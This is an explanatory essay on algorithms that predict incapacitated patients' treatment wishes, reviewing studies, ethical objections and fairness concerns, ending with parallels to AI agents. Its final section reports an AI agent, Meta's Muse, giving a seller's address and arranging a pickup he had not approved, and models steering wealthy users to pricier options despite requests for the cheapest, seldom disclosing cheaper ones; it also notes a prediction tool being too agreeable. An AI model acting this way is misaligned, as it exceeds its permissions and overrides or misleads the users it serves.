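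*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* is based on interviews with 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Assuming, again, that a PPP would improve accuracy, 10 strongly supported it, 11 moderately supported it, and five did not. Some thought it would help other people but not themselves. A man who had decided for his wife after her stroke called it "a good crutch" for surrogates who had never discussed the patient's wishes, but said he knew what his wife wanted. Five interviewees feared that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care.

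Of the 26 interviewees, 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the PPP. They would therefore accept it as a discussion aid and perhaps as a weak default, but probably not as a strong one. The level of support may not be typical, because clinicians picked the interviewees and one of the researchers, Wendler, had helped to devise the PPP. The interviewees' insistence on keeping control is more convincing, because it limits the use of a tool the researchers favoured.

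Despite this acceptance, no hospital had adopted a PPP 18 years after the first proposal, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025). They blame the PPP's design more than its accuracy or ethics. They argue that researchers have built predictors to imitate advance directives, producing a few general preferences for every setting, and have ignored how much time there is to decide and who is involved.

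Their main example is intensive care after severe brain injury, which is Irene's situation. Her doctors had minutes to make their first decision and days to make the second, and her prognosis may change again before the third. A model that gives one answer about CPR cannot help with most of these decisions.

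## Predicting from a person's own words and choices

A population model can take account of Irene's chemotherapy, but not of how she talked about it afterwards. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed an algorithm that would use such material. Engineers would take a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and adapt it to one patient using her own writing, records and choices. Doctors or relatives could then ask it which treatment she would want. Earp and colleagues call this a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) and liken it to a "digital psychological twin".

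Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might find that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might predict from her emails and past decisions that she would want it.

### How a P4 would work

The first step is to collect material about the patient. Earp and colleagues suggest several sources:

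- what she wrote or did, such as emails, social media posts and the treatment decisions in her health records;
- her answers, while capable, to questions about imagined treatments;
- her choices in experiments, perhaps in the form of a game, that make her trade one thing she values against another;
- answers about her from relatives and friends, usually collected after she has lost capacity.

They also suggest starting from a model already trained on population surveys, which would combine a P4 with the older kind of predictor.

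Irene said "Don't let me end up like that" in a car, so the program would have the remark only if Claire reported it. Martin would report the chemotherapy. Unless Irene had written about illness herself, much of the relevant data would come from the two people whose disagreement the program was meant to settle.

Engineers can adapt the model to a patient in two ways. In prompting, they include the patient's text in the model's input along with the question, without changing the model. In fine-tuning, the method Earp and colleagues propose, they train the model further on her text, which changes some of the numbers inside it. Fine-tuning can use more text than fits in a prompt. But prompting lets anyone check exactly which text the model was given, whereas fine-tuning spreads the influence of her messages through the model.

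Fine-tuning also gives weight to repetition. Suppose Irene's messages contain 38 defiant remarks about illness and two fearful ones, all in similar contexts. Training pushes the model to give high probability to the words that came next, so it fits her messages best by giving defiance a probability of 38/40, or 95%. Engineers can change this by training on some sources more often than others. If they trained on the two fearful remarks ten times as often as the rest, the probability of defiance would fall to 38/58, or about 66%. Real fine-tuning does not reproduce frequencies this exactly, but the example shows how much the engineers' weighting could matter.

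The last step is to query the model. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict which treatment the patient would choose, how she would like the decision made, and how certain she would be of each preference. It would be useful to know, for example, if Irene had cared more about her children agreeing than about the ventilator.

### Predicting the next choice

Most tests so far have used people's answers to set questions, because researchers can hide some of the answers and see whether a model predicts them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues prompted OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 with questions from a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly chose between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient.

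The researchers used the answers of real people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy (confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%). In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53% with five sample answers, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten, after which it levelled off.

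Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to surrogates, who average 68%. But the surrogates predicted what real people would say about illnesses such as stroke, while GPT-4 predicted synthetic people's answers to neatly structured questions. The group's follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), describes the earlier 70% as a result for average choices in data where patients' preferences were much alike, so it is weak evidence that the model can tell one patient's preferences from another's.

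For the follow-up, the group generated 605 synthetic kidney patients with varied preferences. Each made six choices between two donor kidneys, and GPT-4 predicted one of the six from some of the others. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one earlier choice to 78.2% with three and 80.0% with five. GPT-4 was probably right so often even with one earlier choice because one kidney was often the better option for nearly anyone.

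Prompting a language model with a person's answers may also leave much of the information in them unused. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models examples of how individual people had decided which patient should receive a kidney, then tested the models on those people's other decisions. In the version without an option to remain undecided, the examples raised one model's accuracy from 58.5% to 64.2% and barely changed that of two others. Simple statistical models fitted separately to each person's examples were substantially more accurate. These decisions were moral judgements about strangers, not choices about one's own care, but the results suggest that a hospital with a patient's answers to 20 dilemmas might predict that patient's wishes better without a language model.

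### Surrogates with a model's help

A better prediction helps the patient only if her surrogate acts on it. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions a model would be right 80 times and relatives alone 65 times. Relatives who always followed the model would be right 80 times. Relatives who followed it in a random third of the cases where they disagreed would be right 70 times on average.

Some critics worry that families would defer too readily to a P4. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and whose children must soon decide about dialysis. They worried that such a family would find a direct answer hard to resist. This seems most likely when relatives are exhausted and want someone else to decide.

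Other relatives may defer to the program too rarely. A daughter who is sure of her answer has little reason to change it because a program's prediction differs, particularly if nobody has shown her how often each of them has been right. A surrogate who chooses what she thinks is best for the patient may ignore even a very good prediction of the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues hope such disagreements would prompt relatives to explain their reasoning and ask whether their own needs were affecting it, though they accept that this could also be stressful.

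### The Singapore workshops

Supporters of the P4 most readily quote a figure of 86.7%, from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026). Sim, Quek and colleagues built a program called ACPAgent by prompting GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train it to speak for them. Each participant chose goals, such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they decided for or against CPR, saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their responses went into the prompt for the next scenario.

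Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but they had read the program's reasons first. Sim and colleagues also published every participant's decision beside every recommendation, which allows a stricter count. ACPAgent matched what the person had already chosen in 56 cases (74.7%). In the other nine cases of agreement, participants had chosen the opposite and then accepted the recommendation.

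| Way of predicting | Scenario 1 (15 choices) | Scenarios 2 to 5 (60 choices) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPAgent | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| The most common choice in each scenario | 12 | 41 | 53 |
| The person's own choice in the previous scenario | – | 43 | – |

As with the Michigan surrogates, the majority baseline has an advantage because it is calculated from the answers it predicts. The last row is more informative, because from the second scenario onwards ACPAgent recommended whatever the participant had chosen in the previous scenario in 57 of 60 cases. Repeating the previous choice worked well for people with settled views. One man wanted CPR in all five scenarios and ACPAgent matched him every time, while the majority choice would have been right about him twice. It worked badly for two participants who changed their answer three times as the circumstances changed. ACPAgent was wrong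 about each of them in three of the five scenarios, and predicting the choices of patients like them would require more than repeating their last answer.

The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. One participant said the program gave her words for what she was feeling, so some people may have understood their own wishes better after reading its reasons. Others may have gone along with a fluent argument. Two participants complained that ACPAgent was too agreeable, which makes it a poor tool for testing whether a stated wish is firm.

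The discussions also produced the kind of evidence a P4 would need. One woman chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she thought it seldom worked, because she had lost her husband and wanted her children to be able to feel that they had tried. A model based on her age and sex would not have found that reason, and a surrogate who knew only that she doubted CPR would probably have predicted that she would refuse it.

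### From stated values to a recommendation

A model with an accurate account of a patient's values still has to turn that account into a treatment decision. Nolan, Balch and colleagues tested this step in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, using 50 invented patients who could not decide for themselves. They wrote five sets of values for each patient, in formats that included numerical rankings, questionnaires and short narratives. Language models then recommended whether to give a treatment, and three experts rated the recommendations out of five.

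Experts gave the recommendations an average rating of 3.92 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Recommendations scored best when the values were given as short, free-text narratives. This is mildly encouraging for families, who are more likely to have stories about a patient than a ranking of the patient's values. But the patients were invented, so there were no real choices to compare the recommendations with, and the ratings measure whether the advice looked right to experts.

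Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, measured how much a model's advice changes when it is told a patient's values. He drew one cancer case and one heart disease case from the notes of American care workers. He made 13 versions of each, one with no stated preference and 12 that each added a different statement, such as that quality of life mattered more to the patient than its length. Four models from different companies each answered all 26 versions, giving 104 responses, and rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

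Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the models' ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit his own index.) When a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, the ratings moved in the right direction in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Without any stated preference, ratings averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make its advice more responsive to them.

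A small shift in advice can be correct, because a patient with chest pain who dislikes expense may still need the same tests. Basu also used only two cases, ran each version once, and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Still, a family might read that a recommendation reflects their mother's love of independence and not realise that it would have been almost the same for anyone else.

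### Wording, majorities and the missing answer

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that trivial features of a question, such as its politeness or choice of words, can change a language model's output. If Claire asked whether her mother would want machines to keep her alive, and Martin asked whether she would want a chance to recover, each might get the prediction they expected. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues answer that people are sensitive to wording too, and that engineers can reduce the problem by combining the answers to many versions of a question. This would help most if the family could see how much the answers varied. If four wordings out of ten reversed the prediction, Claire and Martin would know not to rely on it, though a prediction that stayed the same across all ten could still be wrong about Irene.

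Starke and Jox, who worked on the Swiss population model, raise another problem. Where a patient's text gives little guidance, a fine-tuned model may repeat the most common view from its original training data in the patient's own style. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on technical choices, such as how much of the model engineers retrain and for how long, and that only experiments can settle it. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority, since they are the people a personalised model is supposed to help. A model that always predicted the majority view would still have high average accuracy on questions where most people agree.

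The lack of a true answer to check predictions against is harder to fix. Researchers can test a P4 only as they test surrogates, by comparing its predictions with what capable people say they would want in imagined illnesses. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare predictions from these people's earlier data with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Earp and colleagues argue that the remaining uncertainty affects every method equally, which is a good reason not to hold a P4 to a higher standard than a human surrogate.

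But they also make testing harder by agreeing with a critic that a P4 should predict which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, not the choice she would actually make. If a patient with a morbid fear of needles told researchers that he would refuse an injection, a P4 that predicted the refusal would be scored as accurate but would fail at its purpose. The existing tests measure how well a P4 predicts choices, so even a very high score would not show that it had identified a patient's deeper values.

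### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that P4s fail whatever record the patient left. If her messages contain statements that bear on the decision, her family and doctors should read those statements themselves, because a P4 would strip away when she made them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If her messages contain nothing relevant, the P4 will still answer, based on what the original model learned about people in general. Nobody could tell from the output which had happened, because there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to particular messages.

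Marchegiani illustrates this with the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often said she agreed. More recently she told a close friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Marchegiani argues that training more heavily on the important messages would not help, because anyone who knew which ones were important could read them instead.

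This objection is strong against a P4 built from emails but weaker against one built from answers to dilemmas. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, no single answer stated what the patient would choose next. The information was in the pattern across many answers, which a statistical model can use but a relative reading the answers probably could not. Marchegiani would count such answers as relevant evidence, but reading them does not replace analysing them. However, somebody has to collect the answers while the patient is capable, and people who never complete a directive may not answer 20 dilemmas either.

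Earp and colleagues had pointed to research in which language models used long interviews with people to predict their survey answers well. Marchegiani notes that the researchers put each interview into the prompt instead of fine-tuning a model on it, and that years of messages would not fit in a prompt. A program could search the messages and put only the relevant passages in the prompt, but this would bring the P4 close to her own alternative.

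That alternative is a "patient preference retriever". Asked whether Alice would want life support, it would search her messages and return her own words, with the date, source and a link, under headings for and against treatment, for the family to weigh. The retriever would expose more of her private life than a P4, as Marchegiani accepts, and would leave a divided family to settle the matter themselves. Sorting her words under these headings would also require interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for it. Both are guesses about what Alice meant. If the search missed her conversation with the friend, the quotations would be accurate but the overall picture would be false. But a relative can see that a quotation is under a doubtful heading and dispute it,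 which she cannot do with numbers inside a fine-tuned model.

### Still in development

No P4 appears to be in clinical use. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. This Week Health's summary *Physicians Debate Use of Digital "Clones" to Assist With Medical Decisions* (October 2025) also described such systems as still in development. On a page titled *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the National University of Singapore's medical school describes its version as an extension of an early prototype and reports the 86.7% from the workshops for that prototype.

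The Singapore team now describes its P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people who can still make decisions see how their priorities conflict. Other researchers have suggested using a P4 to draft an advance directive, which the person would correct while still able to. Either use would largely avoid the problem of the missing answer, because the person could say when the program was wrong. Irene's doctor could have given her a page of predictions about herself instead of a blank form, and although she might have laughed at that too, she might also have corrected some of them.

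## Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose researchers test a predictor on patients like Irene and find that it is right 85 times in 100, while the patients' children are right 70 times. Her doctors run it, and it predicts that she would refuse the ventilator. Several philosophers think it could be wrong to act on that prediction even if it is correct. Her doctors have to decide both whether to make the prediction and how much authority to give it. They could show it to Claire and Martin as one piece of evidence, or use it to justify stopping the ventilator over Martin's objection. Most of the philosophers' objections apply only to overruling Martin.

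### Reasons the patient would not recognise

A PPP works largely from facts such as age, sex and religion. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares this with a legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits a woman's car. Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city and Red Bus Company runs the rest, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus was one of Red's. Blue Bus is still probably responsible, which is normally all a civil court requires. Yet the great majority of American courts would not hold it liable without some evidence linking it to this particular bus.

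As a medical parallel, Sharadin describes a practice that nobody advocates. A patient has signed a directive refusing a certain kind of care, but her hospital gives it to her because 99.94% of people with her demographic characteristics want it. People sometimes misjudge their own preferences, so the statistic might be a better guide than the directive, yet she still seems to have a complaint. One explanation is that the hospital treated her preferences as if her demographic group had caused them, when she formed them herself. Another is that the hospital did her no wrong of this kind and only seemed to insult her. A guest who brings wine because his host listens to public radio may seem to imply that her taste came from the radio station, but he can explain that he wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin does not choose between these explanations, though he leans towards the second.

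The philosopher Stephen John objected to the kind of information a predictor uses. In his example, Jane, an elderly and observant Catholic, sees her faith, but not her age, as a reason to choose one treatment over another. A PPP would use both to predict her choice. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes a similar test from O'Neil, under which a prediction may use only information that the patient would see as properly related to her preferences, or at least would not reject.

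Supporters of the PPP, including Wendler, reply that it uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, never as a reason for treating her one way or another. They imagine an unconscious woman who had not wanted anyone to consider her birthplace when deciding for her. The program has a 75% chance of matching the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55% chance if it doesn't. They accept that her surrogate faces a dilemma, but think the more accurate prediction does more for her autonomy.

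This reply is convincing as far as prediction goes. John's objection would also apply to much of what families do, since a daughter who predicts her mother's wishes from her own preferences relies on something her mother would not have counted as a reason. A P4 seems to avoid the problem because it draws on the patient's own words. But as Marchegiani points out, if those words have no bearing on the decision, the program falls back on patterns in the population, and the objection applies again.

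Courts have another reason to be cautious about statistics, because a defendant is presumed not liable and the evidence has to overcome that default. Supporters of the PPP say that doctors deciding whether to ventilate a patient with dementia and pneumonia have no default to overcome. This may be true of that patient, but Irene is already on a ventilator, and in a state that requires clear and convincing evidence to stop treatment, continuing it is the default. A judge there could reasonably refuse to stop her treatment on a statistic alone and still let her doctors tell the family the statistic. The objection is therefore strongest when a statistic displaces evidence about the person, such as a directive or the remark in the car, and weak when the patient left no such evidence.

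### Predicting without asking

Annoni, another critic, argues that a correct prediction does not respect autonomy at all. According to *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025), he thinks autonomy requires a person's own explicit and specific consent. If matching a patient's values were enough to respect her autonomy when she is unconscious, it would also be enough when she is awake. A doctor could then give a capable patient a placebo without telling her if he reasonably believed she would prefer it.

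Earp and colleagues answer that a capable patient's current choice comes first, and that deceiving her undermines it however well the placebo fits her values. They place respect for autonomy on a spectrum, with consent at the top and inferred values lower down. They add that, on Annoni's strict view, treating an unconscious person in an emergency would violate her autonomy. Annoni could reply that doctors may treat her because it benefits her, and that autonomy is irrelevant.

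The placebo case does show that predicting a patient's answer is no substitute for asking. If Irene wakes in her second week, her doctors should ask her about the feeding tube, even if a program could predict her answer with 95% accuracy. They should also wait a day for her to become more alert if waiting is safe.

When nobody can ask the patient, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Annoni accepts that a P4 could help surrogates honour the patient's unique identity, and Earp and colleagues agree that this is one of its purposes. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, notes that if autonomy means making one's own decisions, neither prediction nor a surrogate promotes it. Annoni's objection therefore gives no reason to prefer Claire's guess to the program's, but it does give a reason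 to treat both as less than consent, so that other considerations may outweigh them.

### Wishes about how to decide

Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, imagines Adam, who has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. A brain haemorrhage leaves him unconscious. His mother believes he would want life support stopped, and the rest of the family believe he would want it continued. She is right, but he never told anyone. If the family exclude her, as he wanted, he stays on treatment he would have refused. If he had also objected to computers deciding for him, a PPP that correctly predicted his choice would lead to the treatment decision he wanted, but by a method he rejected.

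Supporters of the PPP reply that most patients care more about which treatment they get than about how it is chosen. They imagine a game show in which a couple wins a million dollars if the wife guesses all her husband's treatment choices, and assume he would not mind how she made her guesses. But the prize depends only on the answers, so the example leaves out anything else he might care about.

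Wendler's survey of patients, whose figures Refolo and colleagues report, is a better test. Of 1,169 respondents, 78.9% would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow the prediction even if the family objected. Another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 54% wanted only for the family to receive it. So most patients' wishes about how to decide support making the prediction but not treating it as final.

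Mainz thinks predicting whether a patient belongs to the 15% may matter as much as predicting which treatment she wants. The best way to find out whether she does might be to run the predictor, but she might object to that too, which threatens an infinite regress. A doctor can often stop the regress early by asking patients while they are capable, "Would you want a computer's prediction used, and could your family overrule it?" The question takes a minute and requires no knowledge of ventilators. Patients' answers would differ. *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning* reports that 21 of 44 care home residents wanted their family and friends to follow their directives exactly, while ten were comfortable with departures, especially to spare the family a burden.

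Irene joked that the children would sort it out. Whatever she meant by it, that is the only remark anyone has about how she wanted the decision made, and a rule that made the prediction binding would go against it.

### Families who feel bound

A prediction could become binding even without such a rule. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so a hospital team might feel legally obliged to follow what looks like the best possible evidence of the patient's choice. In its case of the mother who may need dialysis, her children doubt that the treatment will help, but the algorithm recommends it, perhaps based on three-year-old Facebook posts in which she liked to seem happy to her friends. Her relatives have seen her decline since then, but they may no longer feel free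 to consider what is good for her.

Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use a P4, unless the patient had wanted it used, and that hospital policy should keep people responsible for the decision. They add that relatives already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors. The option to decline protects a family that never looks at the prediction. Once Claire and Martin have seen it, Martin cannot go back to not knowing, and Claire could take it to a judge. So a hospital should first explain to both of them how often the P4 is wrong and ask whether they want to see its prediction.

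The five surrogates who rejected a predictor in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* did so because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, whereas the tool predicts what the patient would want. Some philosophers go further and hold that a family is entitled to decide regardless of what the patient wanted. This is hard to accept when a 30-year-old needs brief treatment after a car crash and could then live well for another 50 years. His family could not refuse the treatment just because they preferred to. Families do have a strong claim to take part in the decision, but they can hear a prediction first and still take part.

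### Planning instead

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they want at least as much effort to go into making such cases rarer. They cite Mertes's suggestion that making a P4 accurate enough might take more work than helping people to write directives. Earp and colleagues point to the poor record of directives. Funer and Hempeler blame that record on poor timing, shallow reflection and weak links with hospital routines, and hope digital tools will help.

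Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, suggests going further and requiring an advance directive as a condition of publicly subsidised non-emergency care, including care under tax-advantaged employer insurance. Many people would then complete one. But a directive has its special authority because the patient made a decision by writing it, and someone who ticks a box to keep her insurance may have decided very little.

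The case for planning is a good reason to fund it, but it doesn't justify withholding a prediction from the family of someone who is already unconscious. Planning and prediction can also be combined, since a predictor could draft a directive for the patient to correct. Sharadin also worries that a system optimized only for accuracy can succeed by making people's wishes easier to predict instead of learning what they want, as video recommendations may do when they draw viewers towards more extreme content. A model that researchers fit once to a survey cannot influence the unconscious patient whose choice it predicts. A program that advises capable people and keeps learning from their reactions could influence them, and if patients went along with its draft, it would look more accurate than it was.

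### Whose messages

Whether to make the prediction depends partly on what data it requires. A PPP needs little more than the facts in a medical chart and some answers from relatives, but a P4 may need years of private messages. Berger, a critic to whom Earp and colleagues reply, asks who should have access to those messages and whether the wish to serve the patient justifies such a deep search. Earp and colleagues would prefer patients to give permission in advance. If a patient has not, a surrogate could consent, or the program could use only public material. They add that a hospital could run the model on its own computers, so that no outside company would receive the data.

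Running the model locally keeps Irene's messages from outsiders, but she might have minded more if her children had access to them. She may have written to friends about Claire and Martin, and a model trained on those messages could answer questions about which of them she trusted. Her friends also wrote part of the correspondence and have not agreed to its use. If Claire consents for her mother, she has to guess Irene's views on privacy before the program can predict whether Irene would have wanted a ventilator.

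Advance permission would solve most of this for patients who gave it. But these patients would probably be the kind of people who also write directives, so those who most need a prediction would be the least likely to have agreed to one. This objection holds no matter how accurate the program is or how little authority it has.

### Patients the data describe badly

Even if a predictor beats families on average, it may do worse for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) uses do-not-resuscitate orders as its main example. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have one. A model trained on hospital records could therefore learn that being Black predicts a wish for resuscitation. The gap may partly reflect what people want and partly reflect mistrust of hospitals or conversations that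 never took place. Forcing the model to recommend these orders at equal rates would erase any real differences in preference along with the bias, so Ahmad wants audits that try to tell them apart.

Records are also a poor guide to patients' wishes for other reasons. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model that reproduced those orders perfectly would mostly reflect the hospital's usual practice rather than what patients wanted.

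Ahmad also argues that training should penalise a false prediction that a patient would refuse resuscitation more heavily than the opposite error, because the first can cause death, which is irreversible. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned similarly in *Cruzan*, and Justice Brennan's reply applies here as well. A model trained this way would also report a lower probability of refusal than the evidence supports, and the family would not know how much lower. It would be better to report the unadjusted probability and let the people deciding weigh the two errors.

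A more accurate tool can be the worse choice if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a PPP cannot distinguish between 100 patients on life support, of whom 82 would refuse it and 18 would want it. The model predicts refusal for all of them and is right 82 times. Relatives who are right 70% of the time, whatever the patient wants, would be right for about 57 of the 82 and 13 of the 18. Following the model instead of the relatives would spare about 25 more people unwanted treatment, but about 13 more people who wanted to live would die. If wrongly stopping treatment is more than about twice as bad as wrongly continuing it, the less accurate relatives are the better choice.

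Doctors could keep much of the benefit and avoid some of those deaths by showing relatives the prediction and letting them say why this patient is unusual. Ahmad proposes letting families and clinicians contest a recommendation and appeal to a body such as an ethics committee. This helps unusual patients only if someone knows them well enough to object.

### Predictions about best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to help intensive care doctors, who often have to decide according to a patient's best interests. They think the objection to impersonal information would not rule out this use, even in an implausibly strong form. Predictors might make these decisions faster, more consistent and more accurate. The paper calls this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could improve the tools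 while the technical questions remain open.

The proposal works best if "best interests" means what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want, because a survey of many people is then relevant evidence even if it contains nothing about this patient. If the standard means considering matters from the patient's own point of view, as Lady Hale held in the case of David James, the objection to impersonal information applies again. What most people want can also differ from what a reasonable person would want. Doctors using a predictor trained on the Swiss answers about CPR, for example, would be treating respondents' mistakes about survival as evidence of patients' interests.

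The harbour still has risks. Doctors turn to best interests most often for patients about whom they know least, including those with no relatives or friends. For such a patient, a prediction may be the only information about her likely wishes, so it could do more good than it would for Irene. But she has no one like Martin to say that it is wrong, so a hospital that used one would need to assign someone outside the medical team to argue against it.

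## What carries over to AI systems that infer a user's wishes, and what does not

In September 2026, Matt Robb of Toronto was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and Meta's newly launched AI agent, Muse, was answering buyers for him. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated a price, gave a buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising anyone was coming. Robb was out, and the buyer left after waiting about 20 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had allowed Muse to reply to messages but expected it to ask him again before a visit.

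When Sood wrote, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Either way, the agent reached a decision that its user had not foreseen and went ahead as though he had agreed. Robb could have answered a text message, whereas Claire and Martin have to guess what their mother, Irene, would want because she is unconscious.

### The user as a capable patient

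AI researchers have a dispute over standards similar to medicine's. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether an agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user, and reports broad agreement among technical researchers that agents should not follow instructions very literally. Instructions, intentions and the user's good correspond roughly to an advance directive, substituted judgment and best interests. But surrogates need those standards only because the patient cannot decide, and nearly every user can. A user about to make a mistake is more like the Denver patients. Interviewers told them the odds of surviving CPR, then asked again whether they wanted it.

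*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a philosophical paper on when AI systems really help people, draws the medical comparison itself. It begins with a man who wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train. His friend drags him off. The paper holds that this is justified only under four conditions:

- the friend knows what the man would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly;
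- the man is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice;
- there is no way to tell him in time;
- the burden of being dragged off does not outweigh the risk of staying on.

The paper then treats patients who cannot decide as a more extreme case of the same kind, citing *Quinlan* and the rule of substituted judgment. It concludes that help should serve a person's own considered goals, but does not conclude that AI systems should overrule people, because a system's estimate of someone's values will often be wrong. Earp and colleagues argue in the other direction that if language models can predict people's non-medical preferences, they can probably learn to predict medical ones. Most other parallels between surrogates and AI agents are inferences from separate bodies of research, because researchers who test agents were not writing about patients.

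An AI agent seldom meets the third condition, because it can usually message the user. The user most like an incapacitated patient is one who can't be reached before a choice must be made, such as a seller on a ten-hour flight whose buyer wants an address within the hour. The agent should ask the buyer to wait until the seller lands, because losing the sale would cost him a little, but sharing his address can't be undone. Irene's emergency doctors put her on a ventilator for much the same reason.

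*Beneficent Intelligence* also accepts software that restrains a user at his own request, such as a lock he puts on his email before he goes out drinking. This resembles the plan that a man with recurrent psychosis might write while he is well. The lock is acceptable because the user sets it up himself, for a limited time, against something he can foresee. An agent that decided unasked that its user was too drunk to write to his former wife would lack the authority to stop him, even if it was right.

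### Instructions and guesses

If writing a directive is a decision, as Buchanan and Brock held, so is giving an instruction. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents treat instructions that way. They gave 13 models fixed lists of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes, and created 32 imaginary users, half of them wealthy. The users made identical requests, and in most conditions the agents could look up their profiles or read their emails. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users.

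Recommending more expensive flights to richer users may be good service when they express no view about price, since they may well prefer a more comfortable flight. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether it is. The practice is much harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models seldom disclosed that a cheaper flight was available. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to its estimate of what the user can comfortably afford. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, apparently because it left less to interpret.

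These agents let a guess about the user outweigh what the user had said. A surrogate who ignores a clear directive because she thinks she knows better makes the same mistake, though she is easier to excuse because she cannot check with the patient. An agent that finds a more comfortable seat can mention it and still book the cheap one, just as a doctor can recommend an operation and still accept the patient's refusal.

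Most instructions are less definite than a price limit. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that an agent may act against its user's wishes because people cannot fully put their preferences into words. Suppose a woman asks her agent to book dinner "somewhere nice". On Friday evenings she orders expensive wine, and at the start of every month she writes herself a note about spending less. To predict what she would want, the agent's designers must decide whether to follow her Friday orders or her monthly notes, and how much to assume she knows about her bank balance. Broström and colleagues raised the same problem about the imagined patient, because nobody had specified the conditions under which that patient decides. Claire and Martin can at least argue about which version of Irene to follow, but designers may settle the question without noticing when they choose to train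 a system on purchases rather than on what people say they want.

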